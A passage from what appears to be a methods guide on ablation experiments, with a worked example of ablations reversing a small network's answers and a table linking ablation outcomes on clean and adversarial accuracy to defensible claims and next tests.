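A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network reads a key as plain if its score is positive and as a code if the score is negative. The intact network scores 5 on a plain prompt and −3 on the matching coded prompt. Here are two possible ablations:

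| Contribution of the removed parts | Score on the plain prompt | Score on the coded prompt | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 on plain, −4 on coded | 5 − 4 = 1 | −3 + 4 = 1 | Reads everything as plain |
| 6 on plain, −2 on coded | 5 − 6 = −1 | −3 + 2 = −1 | Reads everything as a code |

Both ablations remove the entire difference of 8 between the two kinds of prompt. The second also removes a constant of 2, so the model gives both kinds of prompt the opposite answer from the one it gives after the first ablation. Khemais proves that in a model whose parts simply add up, two ablations that remove the whole difference and no constant must produce the same error. If they produce opposite errors, at least one has removed a constant or left some of the difference. In the trained network, the larger ablation removed a constant of 6.3, more than the average score of 4.2 it had to offset.

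The complete reversal appeared in one of five small networks. A sixth, trained on a different task, showed similar reversals for only two of the 60 pairs of prompts tested. Such reversals may therefore be uncommon, and these results are not grounds for assuming that they happen often in large models. They are still a good reason to report results separately for each class, because an ablation that shifts every uncertain answer towards "cat" will make the network look more robust on pictures of cats and less robust on pictures of dogs.

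### What each outcome allows us to claim

The claims in the table are for experiments that run a fresh attack on every damaged network and use several matched controls and more than one trained network. They apply only to the data, attacks and replacement values tested.

| Outcome | Strongest claim | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the set changes neither clean nor robust accuracy | The network can perform this task without the set | Ablate other groups after removing the set, and look for effects that have grown |
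| Removing either of two sets does nothing, but removing both does great damage | The network needs at least one of the two sets | Compare with other pairs of the same size, then weaken one set gradually to look for a bend or a straight line |
| Clean and robust accuracy both fall to chance | The network needs the set in order to work at all | Remove fewer weights, and restore their average contribution as a constant |
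| Robust accuracy falls no further than it does for controls that cause the same clean damage | The set contributes to performance in general | Try a weaker attack or harder clean images, in case a floor or ceiling hides a specific effect |
| Robust accuracy falls much more than clean accuracy, and the controls show no such gap | Accuracy under this attack depends on this set more than on similar weights | Measure clean and attacked margins, to check for general damage that clean accuracy doesn't show |
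| The attack reduces the margin by more than before, and the controls show no such change | Removing the set makes the network more vulnerable to this attack | Repeat with attacks and datasets that played no part in choosing the set |
| Robust accuracy rises and clean accuracy stays the same | The network resists this attack better without the set | Run stronger attacks and attacks that don't use gradients |
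| Keeping only the set preserves clean and robust accuracy | The set is sufficient for both | Test random sets of the same size, and look for a separate set that also works |
| The result reverses when the experimenter enlarges the set or changes the replacement value | The network is sensitive to these interventions, but the role of the set is unknown | Report each class separately, and measure how much of the change is the same for every input |
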